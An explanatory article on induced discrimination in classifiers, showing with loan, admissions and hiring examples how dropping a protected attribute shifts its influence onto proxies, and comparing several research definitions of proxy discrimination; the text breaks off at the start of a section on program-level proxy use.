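# Induced discrimination in classifiers: measuring and removing the influence of protected attributes through proxies

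## Why leaving out a protected attribute does not remove its influence

Developers often delete race, sex or a similar characteristic from a model's training data to guard against bias in automated decisions. Training then shifts weight onto features that correlate with the missing one, such as postcode. This side effect is called induced discrimination. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) defined it roughly as a change in the influence of such features relative to a process free of discrimination, in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. It can arise wherever an organisation uses records of past decisions about people to automate new ones, including in lending, hiring, insurance and criminal justice.

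A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to grant or refuse. To build one, a developer collects past cases, each with a list of features (salary, postcode, years of schooling) and a label, which is the recorded outcome. An algorithm then searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the features. When the outcome is a number, such as an interest rate, the same procedure is called regression, and the argument below applies to both.

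The labels may themselves be unjust. If loan officers used to charge Black applicants more, the records include that surcharge, and a formula that reproduces the records well will reproduce it. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites crime data skewed by heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods and medical data skewed by underdiagnosis.

Z denotes the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the decision may not be based on. X denotes the permitted features, and Y the recorded outcomes. A full model trains on both X and Z, while a blind model trains on X alone. Leaving out Z is the first remedy most people think of, and researchers call it fairness through unawareness.

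### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and redlining

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on a protected group, whatever the intention. The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). An employer can answer a disparate-impact claim by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice relates to the job and the business needs it. Grabowicz (2022), in *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks*, gives the example of a strength requirement for firefighters. The requirement may reduce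 women's hiring rate to below 80% of men's, the usual rule of thumb for disparate impact, but the fire service may still be entitled to keep it. Insurers in the European Union use a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, which Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, trace to a 2004 directive on equal treatment.

The standard historical case is redlining, the practice of refusing people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the Federal Housing Administration, the New Deal agency that insured mortgages, redlined from its start in 1934. Its staff held that no loan could be economically sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live. Fishback, Rose and colleagues concluded that the agency built its method before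 a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew the maps that popular accounts often blame, and that those maps had little effect on where either agency's mortgages went. The maps generally marked Black neighbourhoods in red, according to the Chicago Fed's *Economic Mobility Project*. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968.

The Federal Reserve Board defines redlining as disparate treatment, because the lender acts on the race of the residents. Grabowicz and colleagues use redlining as their example of a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute Z, and they include banks that did not intend to act on race. This broader definition applies to machine learning, because a trained model can weight postcodes much as a redlining bank would, even if nobody intended it to.

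That makes disparate impact the more natural legal basis for challenging a blind model, but the US federal government is trying to limit the doctrine. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its credit-discrimination regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, to state that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that two organisations had sued over the change in October. In June the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional, and argued that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Private and state-law disparate-impact claims in employment are still available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact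 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

Computer scientists have a statistical condition that resembles the absence of disparate impact. Demographic parity holds when predictions are statistically independent of Z, so that for a yes-or-no decision Ŷ the rate of favourable answers, P(Ŷ = 1 | z), is the same in every group. The demographic disparity between two groups is the gap between their rates:

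|P(Ŷ = 1 | z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | z = 1)|

In Adult, a widely used US census dataset, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicted every label correctly would have a disparity of about 0.20. Demographic parity has no exception for business necessity, so the firefighters' strength requirement would violate it however relevant strength is to the job. For this reason, Grabowicz and colleagues consider demographic parity a poor match for the law.

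### What a blind model computes

Suppose the developer has unlimited data and trains by minimising squared error, the usual criterion in regression. The best full model then predicts E[Y | x, z], the average outcome among people with features x and attribute z. The best blind model predicts E[Y | x], the average among everybody with features x, which insurance papers call the unawareness price. (With labels of 0 and 1 these averages are simply probabilities of a favourable outcome.)

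The two are closely tied. Take all the people who share the features x. A fraction P(z | x) of them belongs to group z, and the outcomes in that group average E[Y | x, z]. The average over everybody is the average of the group averages, each weighted by the group's share:

E[Y | x] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z | x)

A blind model's prediction is the average of the full model's predictions across the possible values of the protected attribute Z, weighted by how likely each value is given the other features X. This weighting is implicit in fitting the outcome Y closely from X, even though no step of the training estimates anyone's race.

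Suppose the full model quotes a premium of 100 to every member of group A and 140 to every member of group B. A customer whose other features are shared by nine members of B for every member of A gets a blind quote of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 140 = 136. A customer with the proportions reversed gets 104. These features have no effect of their own on the premium, so the whole difference of 32 comes from what they reveal about group membership.

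Abootalebi and colleagues derive two conditions from the identity, both necessary for proxying. X and Z must be statistically dependent, and the full model's prediction must vary with Z when x is fixed. If the first condition fails, P(z | x) equals P(z), so the weights are the same for every customer and no customer's features shift the average towards one group's price. If the second fails, the predictions being averaged are identical, so the average is the same however well X predicts Z.

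The identity holds, and the blind model does the same calculation, regardless of why outcomes vary with Z. In lending or hiring, the cause may be past discrimination that biased the labels. In insurance, Y is usually a claim, and men and women may really differ in what they claim.

Proxy effects can also be small. Abootalebi and colleagues treated gender as the protected attribute in a motor-insurance portfolio. Age was by far the strongest predictor of gender, yet the odds that a policyholder was a woman fell by only about 1% with each year of age, so the resulting proxy effects were systematic but weak.

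### The loan example

Grabowicz and colleagues work through a loan model simple enough to solve by hand. Let x1 be an applicant's relative salary, x2 a postcode score that is positive for wealthy neighbourhoods and negative for others, and z a code for race, positive for White applicants and negative for everyone else. A clerk who does not discriminate sets the interest rate at β0 − x1, where β0 is a base rate, so better-paid applicants borrow more cheaply. A clerk who discriminates directly sets it at

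y = β0 − x1 − z

and adds a surcharge for non-White applicants. Neither clerk looks at the postcode.

Now train on the second clerk's records. A full model recovers the formula exactly, race term included. For the blind model, assume that all three variables have mean zero and variance one, that salary is uncorrelated with both postcode and race, and that postcode and race have correlation r. When the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have variance one, least-squares regression gives each input a coefficient equal to its covariance with Y:

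- for salary, Cov(x1, y) = −Var(x1) − Cov(x1, z) = −1;
- for postcode, Cov(x2, y) = −Cov(x2, x1) − Cov(x2, z) = −r.

The blind model is therefore

ŷ = β0 − x1 − r·x2

The term r·x2 is the best linear estimate of z from the permitted features, and it replaces z in the model. With r = 0.6, the postcode's coefficient is −0.6 in the model, compared with 0 in the original decisions. Two applicants with the same salary and postcode scores of +1 and −1 now get rates 1.2 units apart, although the biased clerk would have charged them the same rate if they were of the same race. More data would not help, because −0.6 is the best coefficient for predicting the clerk's decisions without z.

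Leaving out race narrows the gap between the groups but does not close it. Suppose z is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half. The clerk's rates then differ by 2 units between the two groups on average. The average postcode score is 0.6 in one group and −0.6 in the other, so the blind model's average rates differ by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is almost two-thirds less. However, the remaining penalty now depends on postcode instead of race. A White applicant in a poor neighbourhood pays a surcharge that began as a penalty for not being White, and a non-White applicant in a wealthy one gets a discount.

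The example also shows a weakness in the business-necessity defence. Adding the postcode to a model that uses only salary reduces its mean squared error against the recorded rates from 1 to 1 − r² = 0.64, which a lender could present as proof that the postcode is relevant. But when the error is measured against the rates the fair clerk would have set, adding the postcode raises it from 0 to 0.36. Real lenders have only the recorded rates. Grabowicz and colleagues worry more generally that a business could claim necessity for any feature that improves prediction.

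### Why deleting the strongest proxy seldom helps

Deleting the postcode as well would solve the problem in the loan example, but real data sets rarely have only one proxy. Ceccon and colleagues contrast the name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, which reveals it only through many pages combined.

Weak signals add up quickly. Replace the postcode with several features, each correlated with z at only 0.3 and otherwise unrelated to one another. The best combination of k such features has a squared correlation with z of

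0.09k / (1 + 0.09(k − 1))

Six of the features together have a correlation of 0.61 with the protected attribute, slightly higher than the postcode had. Ten together reach 0.71, and deleting any one of the ten lowers that only to 0.69, so a developer who screened the features one at a time and removed the worst would barely have reduced the correlation.

For each of eight tasks from standard data sets, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for gender in Adult and above 0.99 for gender in a collection of chest X-rays, but only about 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a set of employment records.

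They then flipped a growing share of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable, trained classifiers on the permitted features, and tested them on unaltered data. They measured the gap between the groups in how often a truly favourable case got a favourable prediction. In Adult, the gap rose from 0.08 with no flips to 0.21 with a fifth of these labels flipped and 0.55 with all of them flipped. In Folktables, it rose from 0.05 to only 0.09, even with all of them flipped. The averaging identity explains the difference. When the features carry little information about group membership, a classifier cannot confine the penalty to one group, and in Folktables the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions fell as well.

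The data sets differ in other ways, so a cleaner test is to weaken the proxies within one of them. Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted the attribute no better than chance. The flipped labels did less damage as the proxies weakened, most visibly in Adult, so deletion does work if the developer keeps removing proxies too.

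Removing every proxy for a protected attribute can also remove information that is relevant to the decision. In a hiring example from Grabowicz, race is associated with both the type of college an applicant attended (public or private) and the length of the degree (two or four years). Past decisions gave no weight to the type of college, but a model trained without race starts to use it as a proxy for race. The length of the degree may well matter for the job, and a developer who removes everything related to race loses that information too.

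## Induced discrimination defined

In that hiring example, the type of college had no influence on past decisions but has some in the model. Grabowicz and colleagues base their definition on such changes in influence. They compare how much a feature influences the decision in a process free of discrimination with how much it does in the process under examination, using a measure of influence from the study of causation.

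### Interventions and the controlled direct effect

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever value it would otherwise have had, and leaves the other inputs alone. With a trained model this is easy: copy an applicant's record, change one entry and run the model again. Write Y_{x,z} for the decision that follows from setting X to x and Z to z. The controlled direct effect of changing Z from z to z′, while X stays at x, is

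CDE_Y(z′, z | x) = E[Y_{x,z′} − Y_{x,z}]

where E averages over any unpredictable noise in the decision, such as a clerk's mood.

Take the biased clerk from the loan example, who charges β0 − x1 − z. Changing race from −1 to +1 with salary and postcode fixed changes the rate by −2. For the fair clerk the effect is zero. It is also zero for the blind model, which has no input for race, although that model's average rates for the two groups still differ by 0.72. The whole of that gap runs through the postcode, and the controlled direct effect of race leaves it out because the postcode stays fixed. To capture it, swap the roles of X and Z and measure the effect of a permitted feature:

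CDE_Y(x′, x | z) = E[Y_{x′,z} − Y_{x,z}]

Nobody can rerun a clerk's past decisions with the applicant's race changed, so the effect of race on human decisions has to be estimated from records, which requires assumptions. Grabowicz and colleagues assume that the features X and the protected attribute Z both directly affect the decision Y, and that there are no unmeasured confounders. They assume nothing about how X and Z are related. The estimate can be badly wrong if a feature is partly a result of the decision. Suppose Y and Z each influence X but not each other. Y and Z will then be correlated among people with the same X, and a model trained to predict Y from X and Z will give Z an influence it never had. This problem does not arise for a model's own predictions, because its inputs cause its output by construction.

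### The definitions of 2022 and 2023

Grabowicz and colleagues start with two legal notions and use them to define direct and indirect discrimination:

- Unfair influence is an influence of Z on a particular type of decision that the law forbids. The US Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids race to influence decisions about selling, renting or financing housing.
- A fair relationship is a relationship between Z and a permitted feature that the law accepts for that type of decision, for instance because of business necessity.
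- Direct discrimination is an unfair influence of Z on Y, where CDE_Y(z, z′ | x) ≠ 0 for at least one choice of z, z′ and x.
- Indirect discrimination is an influence on Y of a feature whose relationship with Z is not fair, where CDE_Y(x, x′ | z) ≠ 0 for at least one choice of x, x′ and z.

Statutes usually specify which influences are unfair, but courts decide which relationships are fair case by case, so a person must judge this before any calculation can start. The definition also does not require Z to cause the feature in question. This differs from causal-path accounts such as the one in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), where indirect discrimination is an effect that Z transmits through an unjustified attribute such as a zip code.

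The definition of induced discrimination is clearest in the version that Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023) gave in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*. Let U be a process free of direct and indirect discrimination, and let something transform it into a new process Y. The transformation induces discrimination via a feature X_i if it changes the influence of X_i on the decision and X_i is associated with Z. In symbols, for some z, x and x′,

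CDE_U(x, x′ | z) ≠ CDE_Y(x, x′ | z), given that P(x | z) ≠ P(x) or P(x′ | z) ≠ P(x′)

If x and x′ differ in only one feature, the change can be attributed to that feature. The new process can be a clerk's practice or a trained model. If it is a model, its predictions Ŷ replace Y.

The definition in a 2021 workshop draft, *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning*, compared "the causal process Y" with a model of it but did not require Y to be clean. The 2022 paper added that requirement but kept the letter Y, which it also uses for decisions that may be tainted. Writing U for the clean process removes this ambiguity.

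### Which process to compare with

In the loan example, the clean process is the fair clerk, U = β0 − x1. Moving an applicant's postcode score from −1 to +1 does not change the fair clerk's rate, but it lowers the blind model's rate, β0 − x1 − r·x2, by 1.2 when r = 0.6. Postcode is associated with race, so the blind model induces discrimination through postcode. Salary raises no concern because its coefficient is −1 in both.

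Grabowicz and colleagues did this calculation differently in 2022. They compared the blind model with the full model, β0 − x1 − z, which discriminates directly and so does not meet their own condition for a starting point. The verdict is the same, because the full model ignores the postcode just as the fair clerk does. More generally, suppose the biased decisions have the form u(x) + h(z), a clean part plus a surcharge that depends only on the group. The effect of moving from x to x′ is then

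[u(x′) + h(z)] − [u(x) + h(z)] = u(x′) − u(x)

and the surcharge cancels. This matters in practice because anyone with the records, race included, can train a full model.

Substituting the full model for the clean process fails when the bias is not a simple surcharge. For example, a clerk might charge White applicants β0 − x1 but count only half of everyone else's salary, charging them β0 − 0.5x1. A full model reproduces both formulas. The fair formula, β0 − x1 for everyone, gives salary twice the influence it has in the full model for non-White applicants. If salary is associated with race, the fair formula therefore appears to induce discrimination by this comparison, although it is no different from the clean process.

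Classifiers have a milder form of the same problem because they usually output probabilities. Suppose a fair process grants loans with log-odds equal to x1 (the log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no), and a biased process adds 2 for a favoured group. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the log-odds in both processes. But the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in the fair process and only from 0.88 to 0.95 for the favoured group in the biased one, because a probability close to 1 can't rise much further. A purely direct bias therefore also changes the influence of x1 when that influence is measured on the probability scale, as it was in Grabowicz and colleagues' 2022 experiments. An analyst who wants to use the full model as a stand-in should check which scale the bias is additive on.

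### Small changes and innocent ones

The definition has no threshold for the size of the effect. If the correlation between postcode and race were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the postcode's coefficient would be −0.01 and the blind model would still count as inducing discrimination. Its mean squared error against the fair clerk's rates, which is r² in this example, would be 0.0001 instead of 0.36. Random variation in the training sample also changes every coefficient slightly, so, read literally, the definition covers practically any model trained on features associated with Z. An auditor can use the definition to know what to look for, but needs a separate measure of size before deciding whether to act.

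A feature's influence can also change for reasons unrelated to Z. Many developers regularise their models by penalising large coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose a lender trains a model on the fair clerk's decisions, with a penalty of 0.25 times the squared salary coefficient. The coefficient then shrinks from −1 to −1/1.25 = −0.8. If salary is associated with race, this change technically meets the definition, even though the labels were clean and the postcode gained no weight. The change would most likely narrow the gap between the groups.

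A missing feature can do more harm. Suppose the fair clerk also considers savings, d, and charges β0 − x1 − d, but nobody recorded savings. If savings have a correlation of 0.5 with postcode and none with salary, a model trained on these clean decisions gives postcode a coefficient of −0.5, as a proxy for savings. Suppose also that savings are unrelated to race, while postcode and race have a correlation of 0.6 as before. With race coded as ±1, the model's average rates for the two groups differ by 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, although the fair clerk's average rates did not differ. Neither the clerk nor the model used race or reconstructed it. Calling the result induced discrimination still seems reasonable, because one group pays more for no reason the fair clerk would have recognised, but the remedy is to record savings. A change in influence is therefore evidence of a problem, but identifying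 the problem takes further work.

### Berkeley admissions and the New Haven exam

In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The figures for the six largest departments, from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, explain most of what happened:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
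|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

More than half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but few of the women did. If both sexes had spread their applications over the departments in the same way, the admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania calculation. The four-point difference is an average of controlled direct effects, which are the effects of changing sex while holding the department fixed, taken over all applicants' departments. Grabowicz and colleagues call such an average the marginal direct effect (MDE). It can be read as causal only if the men and women who applied to a given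 department were otherwise alike. The same condition applies to the 20-point gap in favour of women in department A, which would by itself satisfy the formula for direct discrimination.

Suppose that the small differences within departments were due to chance and that each department's overall admission rate was the clean process. A model that predicts admission from the department alone reproduces those rates, so the department's influence does not change and the model induces no discrimination. Applied to the same applicants, it would still admit about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. The model therefore violates demographic parity but is acceptable under the definition of induced discrimination, provided that department choice has a fair relationship with sex.

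No court ever judged Berkeley's admissions process, although Grabowicz and colleagues treat the relationship as fair because the process was "judged legal". According to The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), nobody sued Berkeley. An associate dean feared a lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine the data. The better argument for fairness is that applicants chose their departments, and Grabowicz and colleagues cite research that people tend to regard features as fair when they are a matter of choice. However, The Refsmmat Report suggests that biases earlier in women's education had steered them towards other fields. If a court accepted this as a reason to treat the relationship as unfair, using the department would become indirect discrimination, even though the data would be the same.

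In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, refused to certify the results of promotion exams for firefighters because they made disproportionately more white candidates eligible. The city had reason to worry, since certifying the results would have meant promoting no Black candidates to the vacant positions. Candidates who had qualified sued, and the US Supreme Court decided the case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in 2009. According to the ruling, even if an employer shows business necessity, a challenger can win if the employer refuses an alternative that meets its needs with less disparate impact. But Ogletree Deakins' *Finds Race-Based Rejection Of Test Results Was Unlawful* explains that the Court found the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking the exams inadequate. Grabowicz and colleagues take this finding to mean that the exam had a fair relationship with race.

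Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, then challenged the weighting of the exam in *Briscoe v. New Haven*. He argued that the city had weighted the written test at 60% and the oral exam at 40%, although the oral exam assessed candidates better and had less disparate impact. A federal appeals court reinstated the suit in 2011, holding that *Ricci* did not bind Briscoe, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court reinstates African-American firefighter discrimination suit* (2011).

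Briscoe's complaint shows why a definition based on changes in influence is useful. Both scores might be proper to consider, but their weights could still be wrong. If an unbiased city would have given the written test 40%, then raising its weight to 60% induces discrimination via the written score. Accounts that only sort features or causal paths into fair and unfair miss this. Grabowicz and colleagues object to such accounts because a decision-maker can use a fair path for redlining if there is no limit on how much influence it may carry. Applying the definition still requires establishing what the unbiased weights would have been, and the definition doesn't provide a way to do that.

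### When the labels are clean

A fairness method can itself induce discrimination. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated 2,000 applicants to an employer that hired purely on experience. An applicant's chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years of experience. The women had five years on average and the men eleven. The women also had longer hair, which the employer ignored.

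An ordinary classifier trained on experience and hair length matched 96% of the hiring decisions, and it hired women at 26% of the men's rate. Lipton and colleagues then applied a method that uses sex during training to equalise men's and women's hiring rates but does not take sex as an input afterwards. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, while accuracy fell to 74%. The method raised women's hiring rate by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and favoured several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

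Hair length, which is associated with sex, had no influence in the clean process but has some now. This is therefore induced discrimination, even though no label was tainted. Grabowicz and colleagues call it "reverse" discrimination because it works against the advantaged group and people who resemble that group, such as the short-haired women.

A linear example shows why the constraint makes a model use an irrelevant feature. Let the clean outcome equal x2, let x2 have correlation 0.5 with z, and require predictions to have zero covariance with z. If x2 is the only feature associated with z, the model cannot use it. Now add a feature x1 that has no effect on the outcome and is uncorrelated with x2, but also has correlation 0.5 with z. The best model that satisfies the constraint becomes 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1. Subtracting x1 cancels the part of x2 associated with z, so the model can use some of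 x2's information. Grabowicz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated classification data, where classifiers under a fairness constraint relied more on both features as the correlation between the irrelevant feature and Z grew. In 2023 they also found distorted influences with methods that equalise error rates between groups instead of hiring rates.

Women's shorter careers may result from unequal opportunity, and some correction may be due, as an employer might argue. But hair length is a poor way to make that correction, because using it helps long-haired men and harms some experienced women. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for a given hiring rate in each group, setting a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any method that hides group membership from the final model. Separate thresholds also keep the better-qualified members of each group ahead of the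 less qualified. But they use sex openly, and their legal status is disputed.

Insurance raises a different problem because its labels are clean and yet depend on Z. In the earlier example, expected claims are 100 for customers in group A and 140 for those in group B. Within each group, the customers' other features have no influence on claims, but they move the blind price from 104 to 136. Comparing these two influences therefore still identifies the proxy effect. But there is no clean process U. Claims are events, not decisions, so no law forbids sex from influencing them, and they have no earlier, fairer version to recover.

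A correction therefore has different effects in the two examples. In the loan example, dropping the postcode brings the model closer to what the fair clerk would have charged. For insurance, suppose the customers' features divide them into two halves, one with nine members of B for every member of A and the other with the reverse. The mean squared difference between price and expected claims is then 144 for the blind price and 400 for a flat price of 120, so removing the proxy effect makes the price a less accurate estimate of real claims. There is no historical error to correct in the insurance example, so the case for removing the effect has to rest on a rule that sex should not affect what people pay, even by inference.

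### When a permitted feature is itself the product of discrimination

An obvious objection to all this is that preserving the influence of X also preserves whatever past injustice has left in X. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a version of the loan example in which salary is x1 = s + z, where s stands for job-related skills. White applicants earn more than equally skilled applicants of other races. The biased clerk's rate is then

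β0 − x1 − z = β0 − s − 2z

With race coded as ±1, equally skilled applicants of different races pay rates 4 units apart. Removing the clerk's surcharge while keeping salary's influence unchanged gives a rate of β0 − s − z and reduces the gap to 2 units.

Grabowicz and colleagues require the lender to correct the salary first and then the lending decision. If the law does not accept the relationship between salary and race, lending based on the uncorrected salary is indirect discrimination. Even the clerk who charges β0 − x1 then discriminates, so that clerk's decisions cannot serve as the reference. After both corrections, applicants' rates differ only because of their skills.

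The reply is consistent, but it is hard for a lender to apply. Someone must decide which features past discrimination has distorted and find data on what those features would otherwise have been. A bank seldom has a measure of its applicants' skills, and Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that the employer is better placed to correct the salary. They also warn that people can misuse any fairness objective to justify their systems. A bank that corrects its lending decisions but not the salaries would still discriminate indirectly, whether it skipped that step deliberately or by mistake.

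## Other accounts of what makes a feature a proxy

An auditor looking for induced discrimination has to know how a process free of discrimination would have decided, and lenders and employers rarely have a record of this. Most other definitions of a proxy don't require this knowledge. They depend on how well a feature predicts the protected attribute Z, on whether the feature affects the output, or on how Z came to affect the decision, so an auditor can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the definition used.

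### The senses of "proxy discrimination"

Some writers call a postcode a proxy for race just because the two are correlated. Others mean that a particular model uses the postcode in place of race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sorted such usages into seven relationships between a feature, Z and a model's output:

- proxy capacity: the feature can reconstruct Z to some degree;
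- proxy use: the feature helps to determine the output;
- target unused: the model does not use Z itself;
- bottom-line impact: the output is associated with Z;
- consequential use: using the feature is what makes the output associated with Z;
- capacity-induced use: the model uses the feature because the feature can reconstruct Z;
- substitution: the model uses the feature because it does not use Z.

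Tschantz found no combination of these relationships that is clearly necessary and sufficient for a feature to be a proxy, and concluded that the term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they are stronger.

Capacity alone excludes very few features, because almost any two facts about people are at least weakly correlated. It also depends on the population, so if a feature were unrelated to race across Georgia but closely related to it in Atlanta, an auditor would have to decide which correlation counts. Requiring proxy use as well excludes more features, but the results are not always sensible. For example, a test for the sickle-cell gene is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia will use it. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, since the gene is much more closely related to the disease than race is to either. The definition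 of induced discrimination is more sensible here, because the test's influence has not changed if the model gives it the weight that a sound diagnosis would.

A definition based on impact has a similar difficulty. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, look for the small change in one group's mix of features that would best align its features and scores with the other group's. They trained a blind model on 5,278 records from Florida to predict whether a released prisoner would be rearrested within two years. It gave Black prisoners an average score of 0.543 and white prisoners 0.438. The number of prior offences contributed to the gap, but the length of stay in prison did not. This identifies a source of the disparity, but prior offences might have had just as much influence in a fair process.

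Of these accounts, substitution is the closest to induced discrimination. To measure it, an auditor trains one model with Z and one without, then compares the weight each gives to the feature. Grabowicz and colleagues compared the loan models this way in 2022. The result can depend on the training method. Tschantz considers two features that both equal the outcome exactly. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when trained on both, and a coefficient of 1 when trained on that feature alone. Suppose one feature is Z and the other is the only thing a fair clerk considered. Leaving out Z raises the other feature's coefficient from 0.5 to 1, so the auditor would report it as a proxy. But the fair clerk also gave it a weight of 1, so the model trained without Z induces no discrimination.

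Tschantz traces capacity-induced use to the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who require that the feature predict the outcome because of its link to Z. Statistically, such a feature stops helping to predict the outcome once Z is known. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fails this condition. Suppose education affects both people's vocabulary and their religious belief. A hiring model that scores vocabulary as a sign of education may then disadvantage religious applicants, but only by coincidence. The earlier example of unrecorded savings also fails the condition, because the postcode stood in for savings, which had nothing to do with race. Prince and Schwarcz would not call that proxy discrimination, but it is still induced discrimination, because the postcode gained an influence that the fair clerk never gave it.

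### Causal paths from Z to the decision

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Someone then labels certain variables that Z influences. A resolving variable is one that Z influences in an acceptable way, as department choice might be at Berkeley. A proxy is one that should not affect the prediction, such as a name. The labels lead to three definitions:

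- Unresolved discrimination: some path of arrows runs from Z to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.
- Potential proxy discrimination: some path from Z to the prediction passes through a proxy.
- Proxy discrimination: P(Ŷ | do(p)) ≠ P(Ŷ | do(p′)) for some values p and p′ of the proxy, where do(p) means setting the proxy to p and letting everything that depends on it respond.

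A sceptic who thinks any effect of Z needs a justification would look for unresolved discrimination, while someone more trusting would accept any effect of Z that does not pass through the proxies.

Because do(p) lets other features respond, the third definition can conflict with a definition based on controlled direct effects, which hold them fixed. Suppose that living in a wealthy neighbourhood gives people access to better jobs, so that salary is x1 = 0.5·x2 + n, where x2 is the postcode score and n is everything else. The fair clerk charges β0 − x1. Moving an applicant from a postcode score of −1 to +1 raises the salary by 1 and lowers the rate by 1. If postcode is the labelled proxy, the fair clerk is guilty of proxy discrimination. The correction that Kilbertus and colleagues derive for linear models is to subtract the proxy's effect on the other feature, which gives

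β0 − (x1 − 0.5·x2) = β0 − x1 + 0.5·x2

After the correction, applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods pay more than others with the same salary. Postcode had no direct influence on the fair clerk's rates, and the correction gives it a coefficient of 0.5, so by the other definition the correction induces discrimination. The two accounts agree only if someone first decides that the neighbourhood's contribution to salary is unjust and that the clerk should have used a corrected salary.

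Tschantz also objects to the requirement that Z influence the proxy. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both cheaper to insure and more willing to do physical work, but neither causes the other. The question would work well as a proxy even though it doesn't meet the causal definition, whereas induced discrimination requires only an association.

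An auditor also cannot tell from data alone whether a score shows unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues show this with two imaginary worlds from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. The records of the two worlds are statistically identical. In the first, Z affects a resolving variable X1, which alone determines the outcome, and the best score is X1. In the second, Z affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects another feature X2, and the best score is Z + X2. X1 equals Z + X2 in both worlds, so the best score is the same, but it shows unresolved discrimination only in the second. A causal account therefore needs a trustworthy graph, just as induced discrimination needs a trustworthy clean process.

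*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* measures how much influence the forbidden paths carry. In its loan example, race affects the decision directly, through the zip code and through income. The direct path is direct discrimination, the zip-code path is indirect discrimination, and the income path is acceptable. For a set of paths π, the path-specific effect is

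P(loan, with Z changed along π only) − P(loan, with Z unchanged)

For the zip-code path, the effect is how much the disadvantaged group's approval rate would rise if its members had the other group's zip codes and nothing else about them changed. Discrimination exists if the effect exceeds a threshold, and the paper cites one of 5% from British legislation of 1975. Even with the right graph, the effect cannot be calculated from data when a variable passes Z's influence along both a forbidden path and an allowed one.

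The threshold applies only to forbidden paths, so Grabowicz and colleagues object that an allowed path can carry unlimited influence. Suppose the average salary score is 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other. The fair clerk's formula, β0 − x1, produces a gap of 0.8 between the groups' average rates. A lender who charges β0 − 3·x1 widens the gap to 2.4 without using race or postcode. The effect along both forbidden paths is zero, but the influence of salary has tripled, so the lender has induced discrimination. A regulator could also limit the income path, but to choose that limit they would need to know how much weight salary deserves, which is already a large part of the clean process.

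### A part of the program that stands for Z

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, instead examine the model's internal calculations. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate calculation and everything that follows. The program has proxy use if the result of some intermediate calculation is a proxy for Z and changing that result can change the output.

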